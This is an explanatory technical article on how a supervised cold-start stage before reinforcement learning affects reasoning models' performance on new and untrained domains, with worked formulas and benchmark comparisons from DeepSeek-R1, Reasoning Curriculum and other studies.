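# Supervised training before reinforcement learning in reasoning models, and its effect on unseen tasks

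## The two training stages and three meanings of "unseen"

Reasoning models are language models that write out long reasoning before answering. Many of them go through a short stage of supervised training, called a cold start, before reinforcement learning. During the cold start, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often only to mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those that reach the correct answer. This second stage usually covers a wider range of subjects, including code, science questions, logic puzzles and tables.

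The practice became well known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built this way. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) called the model a landmark, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats its pipeline as the de facto reference for the approach. Developers still follow it. For example, the operations research model in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) went through a supervised cold start of only 25 updates on 1,410 worked examples before reinforcement learning. However, half of the papers tabulated in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) skip the supervised stage.

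A model's score at the end of training can't show on its own how a cold start in one subject affects performance in others. The score combines three things: the direct effect of the demonstrations, their effect on the later reinforcement learning, and what reinforcement learning would have achieved without them.

### From base model to worked examples

Training starts from a base model, a network that has only been trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that such a model continues text in the manner of its training data and does not follow instructions. Given an exam question, it may well produce another exam question.

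Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective and changes the text. The developer collects pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good response $y$, then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the responses, the standard objective according to Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. For one example whose response is $T$ tokens long, the loss is

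$$\ell(\theta) = -\big(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T\big),$$

and training lowers its average over all the examples. Here $p_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token of the example, after the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss is highest where the example departs most from what the model would have written. The model gets no credit for a correct solution of its own. It only gets closer to the example.

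A reasoning model's response has two parts, $y = [r; a]$, a reasoning trace $r$ followed by a final answer $a$, and the trace makes up nearly all of its length. In a later and larger round of SFT, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used about 395,000 mathematics examples averaging some 6,100 tokens each. They are long because they include doubts, checks and revisions as well as the steps of the solution. One problem asks for the only positive integer $n$ for which the minimum $S_n$ of a certain sum is a whole number. The trace recasts the sum as the length of a path across a grid, uses calculus to get $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, and then breaks off: "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". It rechecks the derivation, accepts it, factors 289 to get $n = 12$, and computes $\sqrt{21025} = 145$ to confirm that the result is whole. A textbook would solve the problem in a few lines,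 and a trace like this one is usually called a *long chain of thought*.

A stronger model, called the teacher model, usually writes such traces, and a filter removes those with a wrong final answer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (Pang, Kong et al., 2025) sampled 20,000 problems from the public NuminaMath collection, had DeepSeek-R1 solve them, and kept 10,000 with correct answers. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) had Qwen3-32B answer each question several times and ended up with 20,480 checked examples. DeepSeek took its own cold-start traces from R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, and had a second model rewrite them to be more readable. Most of these filters check only the final answer, so a trace with mistakes in its working can get through if its answer is correct.

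### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards requires a way to check answers but no example solutions. The model samples several answers to a question. A program compares each final result with the known one, or runs the generated code against tests, and returns a reward. In the setup of Pang and colleagues, a correct answer generally earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and code earns 1 only if it passes every test. DeepSeek-AI added a format reward for putting the reasoning between prescribed tags.

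The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and it grades on a curve. For each question it samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives answer $i$ the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

DeepSeek-R1 uses a group size of $G = 16$. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, with division by $G$ as in Wang and colleagues, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. A correct answer therefore gets a weight of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and a wrong one $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update uses these weights to make every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. A correct answer gets more weight when fewer answers are correct, with $+3.87$ if 1 of the 16 is correct and $+0.58$ if 12 are.

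GRPO also limits how far one update can go. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ under the current parameters, divided by its probability under the parameters that produced it. The algorithm maximises the group average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Once a correct answer has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as it was, making it likelier still earns nothing more in that update. The last term penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. (Some variants drop it; Pang and colleagues do so to leave more room for exploration.)

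If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. A base model that hardly ever solves its training questions will produce little except groups of wrong answers. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, call RL that begins with a success probability near zero a "cold start". Verma (2026) uses the same term in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook of training failures with a chapter on "The Reward = 0 Cold-Start Problem".

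Papers use "cold start" in opposite senses. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), who trained models to detect hateful memes in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, call GRPO without a supervised stage the "cold-start" setting and the supervised stage a "warm-up". *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) calls the supervised stage a "warm start". A reader who finds that cold-started models did worse therefore has to check whether those models had a supervised stage. The two uses are probably less contradictory than they look, since DeepSeek's "cold-start data" is data for starting a cold model. From here on, *cold start* means the short supervised stage before RL, as it does in most of the literature on reasoning models, and *direct RL* means RL without that stage.

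### Counting successes

A model that samples its answers can solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next, so a score needs a rule for counting. *Pass@1* is the share of problems that the model solves in one attempt. Evaluators usually estimate it by averaging over many attempts: for the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, DeepSeek-AI sampled 64 answers per problem and took the fraction that were correct. Ren and colleagues write avg@3 or avg@10 for averages of the same kind. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If attempts at a given problem succeed independently with probability $p$, then

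$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

for that problem, so a model with a one-in-four chance on each try will almost certainly (99%) get there within 16.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in how much they can learn from RL. Suppose both score 50%. The first always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@16 is also 50%. The second has an even chance on every problem, so its pass@16 is close to 100%. The first model would learn nothing from GRPO, because every group of 16 answers would be all right or all wrong, while the second could learn from almost every question. A cold start could in principle turn the first kind of model into the second without changing pass@1.

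### New problems, later-trained domains, untrained domains

Nearly every benchmark in this literature is "unseen" in the weak sense that its questions are not, or should not be, in the training set. This sense covers cases that have little in common.

The mildest test uses *new problems in the cold-start domain*. Ren and colleagues trained the base model Qwen3-14B-Base on their mathematics traces for one pass, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.7% to 48.0%. A gain like this may come from techniques specific to competition mathematics, or from learning how to present a final answer, and neither may help with writing code. It is also hard to ensure that test problems are new. DeepSeek-AI removed training text that shared a run of ten consecutive words or tokens with a test question, but concedes that paraphrases could slip through.

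Better performance on the training problems does not guarantee better performance even on held-out tasks of the same type. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, a small model first trained to imitate an expert's solutions to a set of agent tasks then earned more reward during RL on those tasks than a model without this training. It had no advantage on held-out tasks of the same type. The experiment covers one model and one benchmark, and the proposed explanation, that imitation taught the model task-specific patterns which RL then amplified, is a hypothesis.

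A *later-trained domain* is a subject that is absent from the cold start but present in the RL that follows. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, logic puzzles are a later-trained domain, because the cold start uses only mathematics and the final stage is joint RL, meaning RL on a mixture of domains at once. Their model, Qwen3-4B, scored near zero on logic after the cold start. After joint RL it reached 88.8% on BoxNet, a logic benchmark, against 83.9% for the same model under direct RL. Most of that 88.8% clearly comes from practising logic. The cold start accounts for the five-point gap, if the gap would survive a rerun, but on Zebra, another logic benchmark, the model scored about the same with the cold start (40.1%) as without it (40.5%). At best, the mathematics examples made the model better able to learn logic during RL, rather than teaching it logic themselves. The direct-RL comparison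 is needed to see this, because the final BoxNet score is high either way.

An *untrained domain* is absent from both the cold start and the RL, and it is the only kind of unseen task where a gain must come from something other than practice in the subject. For example, the Qwen3-14B model that more than tripled its AIME score had no RL, so its only post-training was in mathematics. After a single pass through the data, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 44.1% to 46.8%, but its score on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. After eight passes (in larger batches, with the same number of updates), its GPQA-Diamond score was 63.3%, so the measured gain depends a lot on when the model is tested.

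Which label applies depends on a model's training history, not on the benchmark. GPQA is an untrained domain for that model from Ren and colleagues, but a later-trained domain for the models from Pang and colleagues, whose joint RL includes science questions. So both teams could report a higher GPQA score after a mathematics cold start while measuring different things.

A lack of visible transfer after the cold start also doesn't rule out a later benefit. In the logic puzzles, the model showed no transfer at that point but may still have gained something once RL reached the subject. A model could also be better at science after the cold start, then lose its whole lead once a model trained with RL directly has practised science for long enough.

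An "untrained" subject is only one the model hasn't been trained on since pretraining, which already included a great deal of science and code. If the model's science score rises after training on mathematics, a skill may have transferred from one subject to the other, or the examples may only have led the model to write out its working on questions it could already answer.

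## What the supervised stage supplies that reinforcement learning lacks

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally. If a base model never solves a certain kind of problem, or never calls a search tool, its sampled answers contain no such behaviour for training to reinforce. Demonstrations don't have this limit, because the developer puts the behaviour into the training text. The value of the supervised stage therefore depends on what the base model is missing, which varies a great deal from task to task.

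### How often a group of answers carries a signal

A GRPO group moves the model towards better answers only if it holds both right and wrong ones. Suppose each answer to a question is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ answers are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all are right with probability $p^G$, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

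With $G = 16$, and with 32 questions per training step as in the training of R1-Zero, this gives:

| Chance that one answer is right | Share of groups that are mixed | Mixed groups per step of 32 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 56% | 17.9 |
| 25% | 99% | 31.7 |

In the first row, the model generates 512 long answers per step and yields one usable question every two steps. A cold start that raised the model's success rate from 0.1% to 5% would produce about 35 times as many mixed groups from the same number of answers. Larger groups don't solve the problem, because for small $p$ the chance of a mixed group is close to $Gp$. Sampling four times as many answers per question therefore yields only about four times as many mixed groups.

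The formula applies to each question separately, and questions in real training sets vary widely in difficulty. Because the curve is concave, this variation lowers the share of mixed groups. A model that averages 5% correct therefore gets mixed groups on at most 56% of its questions, and possibly far fewer.

The formula is also symmetric, so a model that is right 95% of the time gets as few mixed groups as one that is right 5% of the time. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how Shopee's LLM team trained CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a reasoning model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters. The team reports uniform groups, which it calls "zero-variance prompts", both early in training, when the model is too weak, and late, when it is too strong.

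A uniform group can even do some harm. Huawei's Pangu team, who built a 7-billion-parameter reasoner in *Pangu Embedded* (2025), point out that when every advantage is zero, the penalty for drifting from the reference copy remains, so the update only pulls the model back towards the reference. They therefore drop such groups from the loss.

Both teams use more than a cold start to keep groups mixed. The Pangu team scored each question by how often the current model solved it, then trained on a blend of difficulties. Shopee's team removed questions that smaller outside models nearly always solved, gave code partial credit for the share of tests passed, and sampled more answers per question, which cut the rate of uniform groups by 17%. About 5% of groups were still uniform. None of these methods needs demonstrations, so the sparse-reward argument for a cold start is weaker when a developer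 has easier questions or a sensible form of partial credit.

### A task on which reinforcement learning alone stalled

In *Cell-o1*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) began with neither. Their model receives 8 to 15 cells from one donor, each described by a ranked list of its most active genes, and must match them to a shuffled list of their cell types. It earns 1 if every match is right, 0 if any is wrong, and −1 if the output breaks the required format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf model of the size they trained, labelled 13.5% of the cells correctly, which is hardly better than guessing, and got none of the 1,095 test batches entirely right. The true success rate is therefore below roughly 0.3%, so at most about 4% of 16-answer groups would contain a success.

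When Fang and colleagues applied RL directly to the pretrained model, it repeatedly produced malformed outputs and wrong labels, received rewards of zero or below, and stopped improving. In their comparison of training set-ups, the model trained without SFT failed to learn from the reward, and its answers grew much longer.

Format can't be the whole explanation, although they blame it as well as the labels. The off-the-shelf Qwen model already kept to the format 94% of the time, and the −1 penalty gives RL a signal as long as some answers in a group are malformed and others are not. Once every answer is well formed but wrong, every reward is 0 and RL has no signal to learn from.

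The cold-start data came from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, which answered 10,155 puzzles eight times each. Only responses with the right format and every label correct were kept, leaving 3,912 examples. After SFT on these and GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward, the 7B model solved 32.9% of the test batches, against 19.0% for o1. Filtering out o1's failed responses helped the 7B model surpass it.

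Supervised training to give labels directly, without written reasoning, was enough to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from zero to 24.8%. The benefit of reasoning and RL together was larger on four diseases absent from the training data, where Cell-o1 solved 39.0% of batches, the direct-answer Qwen model 11.7% and o1 28.2%. These are still new problems of the trained type, since the task and the answer format stay the same.

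Running RL without SFT, using a reward that gives partial credit, would settle how much the cold start was needed. Fang and colleagues tried adding the share of individual cells labelled correctly to the reward after SFT, and test performance was about level with the all-or-nothing reward, though slightly less stable. Without SFT, the partial-credit reward would have varied within nearly every group from the first step, because even a near-random model gets some cells right. None of the four set-ups they compared includes that combination, so their result supports only the narrower claim that a cold start rescues RL when the reward is all-or-nothing.

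### Reasons that have nothing to do with sparse rewards

The Pangu team fine-tuned its model on tens of thousands of long traces, partly checked by hand. The team credits this stage with teaching the model to follow complex instructions, notice its own errors, and reflect and correct itself over several rounds. It also expects the stage to make later RL more stable and faster to converge.

Shopee's team argue in *Each Prompt Matters* that the supervised cold start affects how widely the final model generalises. They think narrow or biased demonstrations cause overfitting in particular domains and hinder broad reasoning habits, so they drew their prompts from mathematics, code, e-commerce, dialogue and several languages, with a version of DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. If they are right, a cold start on mathematics alone is a poor choice for a model that has to do anything else. They also say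 that explicit reasoning traces make the model easier to interpret.

Both teams present these benefits as reasons for a design without giving measurements, so the claims are expert opinion. Some are plausible given how answers are checked. A checking program looks for the result in a set place, such as a box at the end, and marks a correct result anywhere else as wrong. Teaching the format therefore raises the measured $p$ before the model has learned any new mathematics, and more groups become mixed. The choice of demonstrations also seems to matter. The Pangu team's model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after training on all the available examples, and 50.4% after training on a balanced mix of easy and hard ones.

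Self-checking is a weaker example of what the supervised stage supplies, because models can develop it through RL alone. During the training of R1-Zero, which had no supervised stage, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. A supervised cold start can teach a model this habit before RL begins, which saves a good deal of compute.

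### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known comparison is between DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero went straight from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to RL on mathematics, code, science and logic questions. Sparse reward was not a problem, because the model already scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME at the start. If it had had the same chance of answering each training question correctly, 93% of 16-answer groups would have contained both correct and incorrect answers. Its AIME score rose to 77.9% over 10,400 steps.

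The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the good start to pretraining. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already generate plausible solutions for RL to select from. Its pretraining data also included some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose, but "direct RL" here still began from a model that had seen some output from stronger ones. Pretraining may therefore have supplied part of what a cold start would.

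*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. It also reports that training only on checkable problems left the model weak at writing and open-ended questions. R1-Zero's replies to users contained little more than the final answer. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, 12 points below its base model (58.6%).

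DeepSeek describes the motive for the cold start as "primarily product-driven". The developers wanted traces that read like a person thinking in the first person singular, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. They concede that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it reflects their engineering rather than any human-like intelligence in the model.

They made the data in several steps:

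1. They gathered thousands of varied reasoning prompts and had R1-Zero answer each one several times, at a sampling temperature high enough to produce different attempts.
2. They kept the attempts with a correct final answer, using a symbolic algebra program to compare mathematical results, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces with these as examples, and people checked the output.
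4. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, tidied the format, translated each trace into the language of its question, and wrote a readable summary of the solution.

The cold-start data for the model that made the practice famous covered code as well as mathematics. The developers collected 5,151 problems from the competition sites Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Because the test cases are not public, they had a model write programs to generate tests, discarded tests that known correct submissions failed, and kept those that caught known wrong ones. They also added short worked answers to trivial sums such as 1 + 1, so that the model would not learn to deliberate over everything.

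After the cold start came a first round of RL, a second and much larger round of SFT (about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others), and a second round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are the checkpoints after the first three of these four stages, counting the cold start, and R1 is the result of the last. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero (direct RL) | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (first RL) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (second RL) |
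|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

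R1-Zero and Dev1 both descend from V3-Base, and Dev1 has had no RL, so the first two columns do not show one model before and after further training. DeepSeek's wording encourages the before-and-after reading by describing Dev1 as suffering a partial degradation in reasoning compared with R1-Zero, which it attributes to the small cold-start set.

The effect of the cold start alone should be measured against V3-Base, and it is large. After two or three passes through a few thousand examples, the AIME score rises from 15.6% to 59.0% and the IFEval score from 58.6% to 71.7%. So of the 25-point gap between R1-Zero and Dev1 on IFEval, about 13 points are the cold start's gain over V3-Base and 12 are R1-Zero's drop below it. Scores fell slightly on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts (20.1% to 17.8%), and on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test (90.1% to 85.7%).

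The RL that followed, from Dev1 to Dev2, added 15 points on the AIME, 4.6 on GPQA and 6 on LiveCodeBench, but almost nothing on IFEval, which tests instruction following. In this pipeline, that skill came from supervised data until the last stage, when RL began to reward it more directly.

It is much harder to tell whether the cold start made RL more effective. Dev2 had a cold start before RL and R1-Zero did not, and Dev2 scores lower on both mathematics tests and on GPQA but higher on code. The two runs also differ in other ways. R1-Zero could write answers of up to 65,536 tokens late in training, and its performance jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit to that length, while the first RL stage of R1 stopped at 32,768. That stage also rewarded traces for staying in one language, which slightly lowered coding scores in a separate test on a smaller model. R1-Zero used 101,000 GPU-hours, against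 41,000 for the training of R1. The results could mean that the cold start let a run with much less compute get close to R1-Zero, or equally that it held the model back on mathematics and science.

The final R1 gives even weaker evidence about the effect of the cold start. According to the supplement, both rounds of SFT started from V3-Base. If so, the model that went through the cold start and the first RL was used only to generate reasoning examples for the second round of SFT, and the cold start affected R1 only through those examples. Measuring that effect would require comparing R1 with a model that went through the same later stages but used reasoning examples taken directly from R1-Zero, and none of the five checkpoints is such a model.

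On GPQA Diamond, the full pipeline scored 4.3 points below direct RL, even though R1's RL training included 22,000 science questions. The extra stages produced readable traces and better chat, but they seem to have lowered performance on science questions.

### Tasks that need a tool

The case for a cold start is different again when the model has to act as well as reason. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base in turn on mathematics, web search, customer service for an online shop, and instruction following. They ran RL directly on mathematics and instruction following, on the grounds that the base model could already reason a little. For search and for customer service, which involves up to fifteen tools, they put a cold start first because the base model could not write tool calls.

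Their scores suggest that a shortage of correct answers was not the reason. The base model scored 6.5% on the 2026 AIME and 13.3% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that they use to test search. By the formula above, search would have offered at least as many mixed groups as mathematics. A likely explanation is that the base model sometimes answers a factual question from memory. If the correct answers in a group contain no search, RL will strengthen answering from memory rather than searching. Wang and colleagues don't test this directly, but their results after the mathematics stage fit it. Direct RL on mathematics raised Natural Questions to 22.0%, before any training in search, and GPQA from 30.8% to 40.2%. Customer service in the retail shop, where the model can do little without calling tools, did not improve (3.5% before, 2.3% after).

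After a supervised cold start and RL on a single task, separate copies of the base model reached 49.9% on Natural Questions and 33.2% in the retail shop. These gains come from the two stages combined, so they don't show how far RL alone would have raised either score. The argument that RL needed help rests on the low starting score in the shop and on the plausible claim that the base model lacked the tool-call format.

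The supervised stage also seems to carry a risk. Wang and colleagues found that SFT typically moved the model's parameters three to seven times as far as RL did. When their training sequence reached customer service, the AIME score fell from 23.3% to 6.0% and Natural Questions from 45.2% to 14.6%. That stage included RL as well as SFT, so it is not certain that SFT caused the drops. After direct RL on instruction following, the Natural Questions score partly recovered, to 33.5%, without any new training in search.

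*MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two stages more cleanly. Its models have to improve a small machine-learning project and can call 67 diagnostic tools that inspect the data, check the code or look for problems in an experiment. Access to the tools raised the success rate of two untrained Qwen models by about one point or less on tasks close to the training set, and lowered the success rates of Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

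For the cold start, the team gave Gemini 3.6 Flash hints based on the reference solution to each of 80 training tasks, including which tools to call and how to act on the results. They collected 100 attempts per task, filtered them, and removed the hints before training the smaller models on the rest. The Qwen models thus learned to imitate an investigator who had been told where to look. RL followed for 100 updates. Success rates with the diagnostic tools, in per cent, were:

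| Model and test tasks | Untrained | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, in-domain | 24.8 | 38.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, out-of-domain | 20 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in-domain | 35.6 | 44.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, out-of-domain | 31 | 41 | 48 |

On in-domain tasks, which reuse the training templates with new data, RL added at least as much as SFT did, and nearly three times as much for the larger model. On out-of-domain tasks, SFT added more than RL, supplying 12 of the 16 points the smaller model gained and 10 of the 17 the larger one gained. This suggests that what the models learned from demonstrations transferred better to new tasks than what they learned from RL.

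The evidence is thin, though. Each out-of-domain figure comes from 100 runs on only ten tasks, so the 4 and 7 points from RL could be noise, and the gains from SFT are not much larger than the noise either. The "out-of-domain" tasks also come from the same five areas of machine learning, with new data sources or prediction targets. By contrast, RL added more than SFT on MLS-Bench-Lite, an outside benchmark of 30 research tasks, where the larger model scored 12.8 untrained, 16.2 after SFT and 24.6 after RL.

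That last figure depends on what the RL rewarded. In most of their runs, Yu and colleagues added a small reward for each tool call, based on how much likelier the call became once the model could see a summary of a verified solution. From the same SFT starting point, RL that rewarded only final success reached 18.1 on MLS-Bench-Lite, barely above SFT alone. The resulting model used an average of two different diagnostic tools per task, compared with eight for the model trained with the extra reward. With success rates of 25% to 36% before any training, these models would have had plenty of mixed groups. But a reward at the end doesn't identify which earlier inspections helped, whereas a demonstration that goes straight from a tool's output to the right repair does.

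## Mathematics first, then reinforcement learning across six domains

DeepSeek's cold start mixed mathematics with code, and the cold starts for tool use trained models on the same task as the later RL. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang and colleagues first trained a model on worked solutions in mathematics alone, then ran RL on mathematics alone, and finally ran joint RL on six domains (mathematics, science, code, simulation, logic and tables). On every benchmark, the resulting models beat the same models trained with direct RL. It is hard to say how much of that lead came from starting with mathematics, because the models that did so very probably also had more training.

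### Why mathematics

RL raises mathematics scores easily. Pang and colleagues cite experiments in which scores rose substantially under random rewards, under rewards known to be wrong, and after training on a single example. Random rewards carry no information about how to solve a problem, so gains like these must draw on abilities the model already had. Pang and colleagues infer that pretraining, which includes a large share of mathematical text, has already exposed the model to general reasoning skills in mathematics, and that RL can bring them out most easily there. The four skills they name are splitting a problem into subgoals, enumerating cases, backtracking after an error, and verifying intermediate results. Once training on mathematics has strengthened these skills, the model should be able to adapt them to other subjects through practice.

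The cited experiments support only half of this hypothesis. They suggest that mathematical ability is easy to bring out. A model could improve at mathematics under almost any training because pretraining left it with ability that it rarely shows, but that ability might not help it read a table. The hypothesis also requires mathematics to be a good source of skills for other domains, which the experiments with random rewards do not test.

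### The recipe, and two changes for Llama

The cold start runs for four epochs (passes through the data) on the 10,000 checked NuminaMath examples, with a peak learning rate fifty times the one Pang and colleagues use in RL.

The next stage is RL on mathematics problems alone (*maths RL*). At each step the model writes 16 answers to each of 256 problems, 4,096 in all, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, drops any group of answers that all receive the same reward. Joint RL then applies the same algorithm to the six-domain mixture. In simulation tasks, the model works out by reasoning alone what a program will output, or which input would produce a given output. Science answers come in many forms, so a language model judges whether they match the reference. Answers in two of the logic datasets can earn partial credit.

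Pang and colleagues developed this recipe on Qwen3-4B. It brought negligible gains on Llama-3.1-8B, so they made two changes. They started from the instruct version, already trained to follow instructions, because the base model followed them too unreliably for the checker to find its answers. They also split maths RL into medium problems followed by hard ones. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a smaller Llama, whose base version produced no correct answers in several domains.

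Pang and colleagues report the two changes only together, so it's unclear which one made the recipe work. Their term "backbone-agnostic" is too strong, because the recipe failed on the second of two models until they adjusted it. The Llama model had also had supervised training before its "cold start", so the effect there comes from adding long mathematical traces to a model that already follows instructions.

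### How the gain divides

Pang and colleagues compare the full recipe with two shorter versions. Each figure below is the plain average of 16 benchmark scores, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct joint RL | 55.06 | 41.94 |
| Cold start, then joint RL | 57.68 | 46.99 |
| Cold start, maths RL, then joint RL | 61.29 | 51.45 |

On Qwen, the cold start adds 2.62 points and maths RL adds another 3.61, so the cold start accounts for 42% of the total gain. On Llama, the cold start adds 5.05 points and maths RL adds another 4.46, so the cold start accounts for 53%.

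Nearly half of Llama's total gain from the cold start comes from one benchmark, CruxEval-O, which asks for a program's output. The score there rose from 23.0% under direct RL to 61.0% with a cold start. The average gain over the other 15 benchmarks is 2.9 points, close to Qwen's 2.5. The 23.0% looks oddly low. The same Llama model scored 50.5% on the companion test, CruxEval-I, and Yang and colleagues measured 27.6% on CruxEval-O for a 3-billion-parameter Llama without RL. Their test settings may differ, but a larger model that has practised simulation should not score lower. Something probably went wrong in the direct-RL run, perhaps with the format of its answers.

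Averaging the benchmarks within each domain gives a better idea of where each stage helped (changes in points):

| Domain | Qwen: cold start | Qwen: maths RL | Llama: cold start | Llama: maths RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.6 | +4.3 | +8.1 | +4.8 |
| Science | +4.9 | +3.0 | +2.5 | +3.1 |
| Code | +1.2 | +2.9 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Simulation | +6.9 | +4.5 | +18.0 | +1.8 |
| Logic | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.2 | +10.1 |
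| Tables | −0.9 | +3.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 |

The cold start's effect varied by domain and was largest in simulation on both models, perhaps because long traces teach a model to track a program's variables line by line. On Qwen it did little for mathematics, even though all the demonstrations were in mathematics. Maths RL improved every domain on both models, although Llama's 10.1-point gain on logic came mostly from one benchmark, BoxNet, which rose from 75.2% to 96.2%. On each model, the median benchmark gained about 2 points from the cold start and about 4 from maths RL.

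The cold start also lowered some scores. On Qwen, the table benchmarks fell, HiTab from 73.8% to 71.3% and MultiHiertt from 52.4% to 50.3%, while LiveCodeBench and Zebra fell by less than half a point. On Llama, Zebra fell by 2.6 points, MBPP (short programming tasks) by 1.6, MultiHiertt by 1.3 and HumanEval (also programming) by 0.5, which is less than one of its 164 problems. Only Zebra and MultiHiertt fell on both models. After maths RL was added, final scores on all of these benchmarks were higher than with direct RL.

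### Scores after each stage

Pang and colleagues also plot each domain's average after the cold start, after maths RL and after joint RL. They publish these averages only as charts, but describe three patterns that hold for both models.

Scores in mathematics, science and tables rise at every stage, so maths RL improves results on science and table questions before the model has practised them.

RL on mathematics lowers the code and simulation scores reached after the cold start. Pang and colleagues suspect overfitting to mathematics. Some other experiments have found the same drop, but not all. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B with different mathematics data and then tested it on code. With competition-style problems, the code average fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. With CountDown, an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers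 to reach a target, it fell to 29.6%. With the competition-style problems, HumanEval rose from 70.1% to 82.0% while MBPP dropped from 64.8% to 39.2%. A model that has forgotten how to program should not improve on HumanEval, so the MBPP drop may have more to do with how the model presents its answers. RL on mathematics and code together brought the code average to 75.1%, slightly above RL on code alone.

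By contrast, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA report in *Nemotron-Cascade* that RL on mathematics also improved code benchmarks in their earlier work, which surprised them. So the drop is not inevitable and depends on the model and the data.

In Pang and colleagues' runs, joint RL recovers the loss. The model that went through maths RL starts joint RL worse at code than the model that skipped it, but finishes higher on both code and simulation. Its starting score was evidently a poor guide to how much it could still learn, because two models with equal pass@1 can give RL very different amounts to learn from.

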